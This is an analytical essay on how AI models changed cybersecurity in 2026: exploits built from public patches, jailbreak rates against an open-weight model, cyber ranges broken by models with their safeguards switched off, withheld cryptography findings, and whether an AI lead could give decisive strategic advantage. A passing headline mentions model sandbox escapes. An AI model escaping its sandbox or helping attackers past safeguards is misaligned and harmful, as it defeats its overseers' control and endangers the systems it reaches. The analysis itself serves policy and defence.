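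The researchers first gave the models 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites. The models received the changed source code and working copies of the engine from before and after each fix, but not Mozilla's description of the flaw. Mythos Preview used 14 of the flaws to crash the engine and turned eight into working exploits. It finished the first exploit in less than an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The next best model, Opus 4.8, built two exploits. In these cases, Mozilla released the fix to users a median of 19 days after publishing it in its source code.

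The second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Because the Windows source code is secret, Mythos Preview had to work from the compiled program. It again built eight exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. No other model built one. The cost was $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Microsoft's automated update service takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's computers, and forces a restart only on day 11. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to attract attacks, but the model could crash Windows with 13 of those 14.

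Real attacks would be harder than these tests. The Firefox exploits worked against the engine alone, without the browser's other protections, and the Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the target's computer. An attacker must also find victims and avoid detection. But building the exploit required the rarest skills.

These results create a problem for Project Glasswing. Every repair gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes, and the patch gap becomes more dangerous when a machine can turn that clue into an exploit within hours. Users who update quickly benefit from the extra repairs, but owners of hospital equipment or factory controllers, who may be able to update only at fixed times, could be worse off.

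By the autumn, the same method no longer required Anthropic's model. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The model built a web page that stole a file from any visitor's computer without a click. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and the fastest took 12 hours, although the researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparation. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about the same in total but failed.

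### After the capability spread

In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%. This low rate is reassuring about the months when only closed models could do what Mythos Preview did, but GLM-5.3's weights came out two months later, and investigators may not yet have noticed every attack.

GLM-5.3 also has much weaker protection against misuse than its closed rivals. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed on Claude models. Fasano's team works for a competitor of Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues had a similar experience when no provider of GLM-5.3 refused to run their attacks.

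Some security experts had worried more about privately run models than about Mythos Preview from the start. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most criminals are held back by many ordinary tasks, such as moving through a victim's network and keeping access to it, rather than by any single one. For this work, a moderately good model that nobody monitors may be more useful than a brilliant one whose maker can see what they are doing.

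In October, developers disclosed a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, which companies use to store and manage their code. Some people called it "Black October". Lambert cites a report that the firms that companies call after an attack were overstretched. He gives little weight to a major security incident at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, because that industry has always had many hacks. A wave of disclosures is mixed news, since each one means that someone found a flaw and told the developers.

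Better evidence of harm came on 24 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. However, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were using both cheap open models and illegally resold access to closed ones, so open weights can't be the whole explanation. The NCSC also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. These findings are closer to Saxe's prediction than to a flood of new zero-days.

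### Whether the warnings were exaggerated

A few weeks before the October wave, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought existing trends in attacks would have accelerated, without a sudden jump. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. By contrast, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had warned that the consequences could be severe.

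On 30 October Lambert largely stood by this view, but said he was nervous about it and that he is not a security expert. He also thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the whole industry has to change how it maintains software, at considerable expense. He is optimistic because an exploit is only one part of an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, is useless until the attacker gets people to visit the web page.

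But defenders had almost five months to prepare for GLM-5.3 and would have had none if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing with this head start. If they are right, a quiet September shows that the warnings worked and is little evidence of what would have happened in April. Lambert's comparison also depends on GLM-5.3 being as good as Mythos Preview, and the rankings cast doubt on that.

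Early patching probably isn't the whole explanation. GLM-5.3's maker says the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects in August, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview's help, but GLM-5.3 could still break into every Firefox release that Ament and colleagues tried. It couldn't break into Chrome, made by Glasswing partner Google, but Chrome may already have been a harder target. If attackers could still find thousands of flaws and no catastrophe followed, something else must have held them back, at least for a while. A fairer test of Glasswing would compare attacks on partners' products with attacks on similar products whose makers had no early access.

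### Attackers first, defenders later

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) predicted in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that a growing effort to find vulnerabilities on both sides would first favour attackers and later defenders. A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them, independently of each other. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders have missed, which number

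*Np*(1 − *p*).

With 100 flaws, attackers have 9 to use when each side finds 10% of them, and 25 when each side finds half. When each side finds 90%, attackers again have 9, because defenders have found almost all the flaws that attackers could use.

This assumes that defenders repair everything they find, which was not true in 2026. If they repair only a share *r* before attackers strike, the number of usable flaws is

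*Np*(1 − *rp*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | Defenders repair 75% | Defenders repair 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 31 | 46 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 78 |
| 100% | 0 | 25 | 85 |

The last column is close to Glasswing's results for open-source software in May. At that rate, every improvement in searching helps attackers, and the later phase that favours defenders never begins. In this version of the model, that phase begins only if defenders repair more than half of what they find.

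The value of a head start depends on repair in the same way. Suppose a project has 100 flaws and attackers can find 40 of them. If defenders repair every flaw they find, a better model that lets them find 80% of those 40 flaws instead of 40% leaves attackers with 8 usable flaws instead of 24. If defenders repair only 15% of what they find, the better model reduces the number from about 38 to 35. On these assumptions, Anthropic's lead was worth little to a project that had no one to write patches.

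Events in 2026 fit the first half of the prediction only loosely. Attacks increased as AI made it easier to search for flaws, but most of the attacks the NCSC described did not depend on newly found ones. Curl is a small example of the second half, since after enough searching Mythos Preview had almost nothing left to find there. Vendors have also started to repair flaws faster, and Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week.

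The model leaves out two opposing effects. Attackers and defenders who use the same AI models tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. But a stronger AI model finds flaws that earlier ones could not, even in software that defenders have already searched, which restarts the cycle.

### How the leaders moved ahead again

Anthropic had a stronger model before most rivals had matched the old one. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes five attacks that an unreleased model had built over the previous few months. One took control of a Linux machine without any action by its user, and others needed a single click to break into Safari and Chrome, the browser that GLM-5.3 could not compromise. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting,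 Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the public version also got better at finding vulnerabilities with its November release.

Anthropic was no longer the only developer with one ability, but it was gaining other abilities. In October it also opened its strongest cybersecurity tools to more approved professionals, which suggests it saw less reason to restrict them once other developers had something similar.

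The repairs outlasted the lead, but they aren't a lasting strategic gain. A patch for Linux protects servers in China as well as in the United States, so it gives neither country more power over the other. Anthropic may have won customers and a better reputation, though nobody has measured how much of that will last. It chose to use the lead mainly for defence, but a government with the same model could have kept the thousands of flaws secret and used them to enter rivals' networks. The Glasswing record is therefore a poor guide to what a hostile actor could have gained in the same five months.

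In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. However, the network had no active defenders, a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

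In under eight months, the hardest network AISI had seen a model break into went from a weakly defended one to a well-protected one, and a different company's model broke into the second. It is too early to say that only OpenAI's models can do this, because AISI has so far tested only those models on Zero Energy, though it plans to test other developers' models later. If Mythos 5.2 also gets in, OpenAI may never have had an exclusive lead on this task.

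## Secret cryptography results found by AI in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer kind just coming into wide use. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet already relies on. They reported these to the US government and kept the details secret. People often confused the withheld findings with the lattice papers, but the two companies say they are unrelated.

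### The lattice papers

Most secure connections depend on RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve these problems, but nobody has built one yet. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) explains that the lattice version hides the secret in a many-dimensional grid that is easy to navigate with the key and very hard without it.

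Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, whose regular algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use such lattices. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic showed the results to several outside cryptographers who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard.

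The number of steps the attack needs starts out enormous but grows unusually slowly as the lattice gets bigger. If *n* is the size of each component of the lattice and the number of components stays fixed, the number of steps is about *n* raised to some multiple of log *n*. To illustrate with invented constants, an older attack might take 2 to the power *n*/2 steps and the new one 2 to the power 32(log₂ *n*)².

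| Component size *n* | Older attack, steps as a power of 2 | New attack, steps as a power of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 2,048 |
| 1,024 | 512 | 3,200 |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 6,272 |

The new attack needs less computation only in the last row. ML-KEM and ML-DSA never use an *n* that large, because they keep *n* at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

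The panel still expects the attack to improve soon, and Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. But Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG advised everyone to keep switching to the new standards, since a quantum computer could break today's methods with far less effort. The papers are public, so they give nobody a secret advantage.

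### From the first reports to the joint statement

Much of the story of the withheld findings comes from unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | AI companies tell US officials about their progress | Press reports; the companies confirm the disclosure but not the date |
| October and November | Companies pause research at the NSA's request | Press reports only |
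| 2 December | US agencies announce the discoveries and the NSA urges a faster switch | Public statements |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI describe the findings in general terms | Public statement |

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

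The NSA then asked for a pause in this research, as The New York Times first reported on 3 December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei could not tell whether every company had complied. Reuters' sources said that all three had, with Anthropic holding off since October and Google nearly at a standstill since November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026).

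On 2 December the NSA and two other government cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of national security systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told them to remove several methods it does not approve for such systems, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, though it did not say that any of these were broken. Eight technology companies backed the faster switch. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports a cryptographer's view that such a warning from the NSA was rare. Bitcoin fell by as much as 14% the next day.

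Anthropic and OpenAI issued their joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause or mention the NSA's reported request.

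Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and a right to see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

### What is still secret

Neither the government nor the companies have named the affected methods. They also haven't said whether the findings weaken those methods or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

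In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) collected several experts' guesses about the discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, looked at which methods the NSA wanted removed. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was broken. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

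Even if Schneier's source is right, "broken" could mean very different things. Breaking P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Cryptographers might call it broken if an attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, although a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need two weeks.

Outsiders also don't know when the companies made their discoveries, or whether any other state has made them.

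### How close this comes to a stockpiled zero-day

These findings resemble a stockpiled zero-day more closely than Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview did. That lead was in a general skill, whereas the withheld findings are knowledge of particular weaknesses, which stays useful until people stop using the affected methods. Very few people have this knowledge. Nolan (2026) reports in *‘This isn’t over’* that Prince confirmed Cloudflare had been briefed, so some outsiders know at least part of the secret. Soghoian understands that those who know have promised not to talk.

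Others could also find the weaknesses independently. Anthropic and OpenAI worked separately, so if they found the same weakness, one such collision has already happened. The collision rates measured for software flaws are a poor guide to the chance of another, because until recently nobody searched for mathematical weaknesses with such capable AI. The government's warning may make another discovery more likely, because rivals can learn from it that there is something to find. Valsorda's inference shows that the advice about which methods to remove could also suggest where to look.

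Unlike with a zero-day exploit, nobody is known to have a working attack. Skill is the main obstacle to turning a software flaw into an attack, but here the main obstacle may be the cost of computing, which would favour rich states and large AI companies over criminals.

The companies also told the government so that repair could begin, whereas the owner of a stockpile tells no one. The government could still have a stockpile of its own. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, already knew of the weaknesses and was exploiting them. Only people with access to classified information can answer. If the NSA was exploiting them, AI companies have rediscovered one of its most valuable secrets, which will gradually become useless as people switch to new cryptographic methods. Soghoian also doubts that the Vulnerabilities Equities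 Process covers mathematical attacks, so other agencies may never have had a say.

### Why the repair takes years

Microsoft could repair the flaw behind EternalBlue by sending out an update to its own software. A weakness in a cryptographic method affects every product that uses the method, and no single company can fix them all. Both ends of a connection must also support the replacement. A bank can install the new method in a week, but it must either keep accepting the old one or turn away customers who haven't updated their phones.

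Some equipment will need new hardware. The NSA warned that organisations buying systems without post-quantum protection now may have to replace them later at great cost. An order President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The post-quantum standards already exist, so the delay is in effect a patch gap that could last more than eight years.

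These dates will probably move earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, said on 3 December that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems off those methods by mid-2027 rather than over several years. Soghoian worries that rushing without proper testing will take important systems offline, as careless network changes have done before.

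Rivals could make the same discoveries before even the quickest of these repairs is finished. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models are 90 days behind American ones. If the American companies made their discoveries in the summer, a rival 90 days behind could have repeated them by early December. The estimates are for AI in general, though, and a rival with an equally good model might search in the wrong place or lack the computing power.

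The next repair should be quicker if organisations now build systems that let them easily replace one cryptographic method with another. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that this flexibility has become a better measure of readiness than trust in any one algorithm.

### Messages recorded before the switch

A software patch stops an attacker from using the flaw again, but a switch to new cryptography protects only messages sent afterwards. In its announcement, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

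Two computers normally start a secure connection by using RSA or an elliptic curve to agree on a temporary key, which then encrypts everything else. A spy who can't break that first step can still record the whole exchange. If the spy learns to break the method years later, they can recover the temporary key from the recording and read the messages.

Suppose an embassy sends a message in 2027 that must stay secret until 2042, and a rival records it. The embassy switches to a post-quantum method in 2030, and the rival learns to break the old one in 2032. The rival can then read the message ten years before it stops being sensitive, and nothing the embassy does after 2027 can close the exploit window for that message.

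Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are less of a problem. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts the old signature method, so switching to a new one ends the danger. This may be why the federal deadline for signatures is a year later than the one for keys.

A sudden cryptographic break would most help states with large archives of intercepted traffic. A criminal group that learned of it on the same day would have few old recordings to decrypt. Even for a state, most of the decrypted messages would probably change nothing, as with other espionage.

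### Whether to slow the research

VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. This is a reasonable argument for the pause that some officials favour, because China can't steal results the companies haven't produced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about such research, because code-breaking is a huge national security issue.

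Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about what they disclose but opposes slowing their research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI companies. She argues that if research slowed, adversaries would still make similar discoveries, while defenders would lose the scrutiny that makes cryptography trustworthy. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Soghoian agrees with her about containment, and told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The joint statement also cites Goldwasser, which seems at odds with Altman's remarks a day later.

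The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support Goldwasser's argument, although two American companies with similar models and resources are more likely to find the same things than a company elsewhere. Her argument is also stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause, because keeping a result secret for another year may be worthwhile if important systems switch in the meantime, even if it can't be kept secret forever.

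A pause gains that time only if it slows rivals, and it probably slows them mainly by leaving less to steal. The companies have published neither the withheld findings nor their methods, so a rival doing its own research loses little when they pause. By early December the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources, which is a large part of a 90-day lead. The pause also leaves defenders less sure which cryptographic methods to replace first.

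Letting a small team continue under the NSA's supervision would avoid some of these drawbacks. But the NSA would be among the first to learn of any new weakness, and it is the agency with the most to gain from keeping one secret. CIRG wants AI companies to share which systems resisted their attacks and how hard they tried to break them. If the NSA classified that work, the people choosing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves might never see it.

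## Whether an AI lead behaves like a stock of exploits

An exploit and an AI lead both let their holder do something others can't yet. But they differ in how many uses the advantage has, what happens when it ends, and how much the holder reveals by using it. Each difference affects the chance of a lasting gain.

### Breadth, expiry and exposure

An exploit gives access to particular systems, while a model can do many kinds of work. EternalBlue got the NSA into Windows computers, but the agency still needed analysts to read what it collected and officials to act on it. In the earlier illustration, only one theft in 125 changed anything. A model that read everything and recognised whatever mattered would raise this to one in 25, but someone would still have to persuade a minister to act.

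A broad lead is more likely to produce lasting gains, because the leader can choose work whose results last, such as designing a weapon or the next model. But a broad lead can also be small. An exploit lets its holder into a system that others cannot enter, whereas a model that is six months ahead may only do what its rivals do with fewer mistakes. The value of an AI lead is also hard to judge, even within one field. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviewed 66 arguments and propositions about cyber conflict and concluded that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

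Unlike a patched exploit, an AI leader's model still works after a rival catches up, and so does whatever the leader built with it. The leader can keep using the model to maintain and defend what it gained, which makes lasting gains more likely. An intelligence service, by contrast, can't use a patched exploit to get back into a network after defenders remove its implant.

Once a rival's models are as good as the leader's, the leader no longer has an advantage in capability, however the rival caught up. The rival can also undo some of what the leader gained from its lead, by using its own model to find the leader's implants or design a defence against the leader's new weapon. Lohn lists the propositions that superiority in cyberspace is fleeting and that advantage comes from using capabilities rather than possessing them. Both could equally describe AI.

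Using a model for private research reveals much less than using an exploit, which can expose the flaw it relies on. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the pace of progress. The faster pace is clear only when the scores of unreleased models are included. A leader can therefore use its advantage every day while its rivals underestimate how far ahead it is.

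Secrecy also limits what the leader can gain. A hidden lead is no use for coercion, because nobody gives in to a threat they don't know about. The lead may be hard to hide anyway, since a country that builds thousands of autonomous drones will probably have to test them where satellites can see, and researchers who change jobs take what they know with them.

Unlike an exploit, an AI model can help build its own replacement. If that process is fast enough, a lead might grow instead of expiring. Most arguments that a short AI lead could be decisive rely on this possibility.

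### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, made one such argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He started from a prediction by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project would still gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, though many people thought such gradual progress, shared among many projects, ruled that out.

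He started with history. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. Naval technology changed so quickly that one new ship could sometimes defeat a whole fleet of the previous type. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster.

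Kokotajlo then explained how a single project could get that far ahead. Each project can use every public discovery plus its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with, even if all the others together discover more. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research would. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed another four years to make its first bomb. He also thought investors or governments would support a leading project for years without a profit, so it wouldn't have to sell its discoveries.

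Rivals could respond by pooling their research. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a small number of talented people talking to each other. He added that a successful coalition would be another project that might gain a decisive advantage.

In his main scenario, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. That figure is too high even on his own assumption that progress would be 10 to 100 times as fast, which makes six months worth 5 to 50 years. At the slow end, the lead would be worth far less than the 30 years he considered decisive.

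### The flaw he found

Within a few months, Kokotajlo noticed a more serious problem, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a follower needs only about 3.6 months to make the discoveries that used to take three years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need ten times as many secret ideas.

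In Kokotajlo's analogy, two projects that keep all their discoveries secret are like identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in time becomes much shorter.

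What happens to a lead worth six months of progress depends greatly on which developer speeds up. Here a month of progress is what either developer achieved in a month at the old pace, and "doubles" means that a developer starts to progress twice as fast.

| Who speeds up | Lead after 6 months, in months of progress | Time the follower then needs to reach the leader's current level | Lead after 12 months, in months of progress |
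|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader doubles | 12 | 12 calendar months | 18 |
| Both double at once | 6 | 3 calendar months | 6 |
| The follower doubles six months after the leader | 12 | 6 calendar months | 12 |

If a leader six months ahead doubles its speed and the follower doesn't, then over the next six months the leader makes 12 months of progress at the old pace while the follower makes six. The lead grows from six months of progress to 12 and keeps growing. If both double their speed at once, the lead in progress stays the same, but the follower can cover it in half the time, so the leader has half as long to use its advantage. If the follower instead repeats the leader's path six months late, it falls further behind in progress until its own speed doubles, but it stays six months behind in time.

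It isn't obvious whether a lead in ideas or a lead in calendar time matters more. Winning a battle may depend on how much better the leader's weapons are, which is closer to the lead in ideas, while finishing a plan before rivals can interfere depends on calendar time. When a reader asked whether a decisive advantage should depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo replied that it might and admitted that his model was "a bit janky".

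Doubling the pace of progress would not be enough to produce a lead like the one he had in mind. If the leader moved at twice the old pace and the follower stayed at the old pace, a six-month lead would take 29.5 years to grow into 30 years of progress. If the follower repeated the leader's path six months late, both would have to reach 60 times the old pace for the gap to be that large.

Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be decisive during such rapid progress and that leads of this length were common. He no longer believed that a leader could easily keep one while everyone else sped up too. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage. But he had become more interested in points of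 no return, after which people could no longer prevent a bad outcome, whether or not anyone could conquer the world.

### Fuel, supplies and aims

Another weakness of the comparison between Germany in 1939 and the world of 1910 is that the German army's strength would have depended on much more than the age of its designs. Its tanks needed large quantities of fuel, steel and spare parts, and the world of 1910 could not have supplied enough. An army sent back in time might have run out of petrol partway through its first campaign, or it might have captured enough industry to adapt within a year or two.

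An AI leader likewise depends on electricity, advanced chips (most of which come from Taiwan), and customers or a government to pay for it. A country whose model is years ahead in weapon design still can't use the new weapons until factories have built them.

Military superiority may also fail to deliver what a state wants. In 2001 the United States invaded Afghanistan, where most serious weapons dated from the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. It overthrew the Taliban government within weeks, but the Taliban retook the country 20 years later. The Americans had something like the technological lead Kokotajlo considered decisive, but they were trying to build a stable government, which is much harder than winning battles. A state that only wanted to destroy its rival's data centres would need far less.

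### Evidence that one company has sped up

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR is more confident that faster growth in computing power for training is not the cause.

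The estimate of twice the old pace is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If Anthropic alone had sped up, a six-month lead would grow in half a year to 7.8 or 18 months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

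METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which can't show whether the company is pulling away from its rivals. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times the old pace. METR suggests two explanations, both about measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The lower estimate therefore may not mean that other developers have sped up less.

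Whether an AI leader keeps accelerating alone depends largely on what causes the acceleration. If most of it comes from using AI in research, a follower should speed up in the same way some months later, once its own models are as good. If the leader sells its best model, rivals may be able to use it in their own research immediately, and both sides would speed up together. The leader accelerates alone only if something else holds the follower back, such as a shortage of chips.

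Chips could well do so, because they limit how much an AI developer gains from faster researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working for overall progress to double. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if it matters as much as their own labour, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. They must then be working four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times because easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12 times.

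On Cotra's assumptions, a second doubling would take roughly another fivefold increase in labour, and more if new ideas become harder to find. A follower with plenty of chips but slower researchers might therefore stay closer to the leader than expected. Even so, Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time.

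*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making AI research faster without more computing power. Erdil describes the extreme case of this speedup as ten years of progress in six months. If that happened, a follower six months behind on the same path would be ten years of progress behind, which is far more dangerous than anything in the table above.

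Outsiders may also learn about an acceleration too late to respond. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review 113 days after that date. When both sides have doubled their speed, the follower needs only three months to reach the leader's current level, so the public could hear about the leader's exclusive ability after the follower had matched it.

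### What distillation gives a follower

A follower can save research time through distillation, which means training on the leader's outputs. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of doing this, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, and that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. They also say it has significantly shortened the companies' development times.

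Billions of tokens is a small amount of training text. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, so ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1% of the total. But a model can learn much more from a leading model's worked solution than from an ordinary web page of the same length. The token count is therefore weak evidence of how far behind the Chinese companies would be without distillation.

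People involved disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. One American official considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has reason to blame copying, and the other two have reason to play it down. A fair test would compare companies that distil heavily with similar ones that don't.

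The practice has spread beyond commercial products. Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). In this case, an American lead partly helped the military it was supposed to outmatch.

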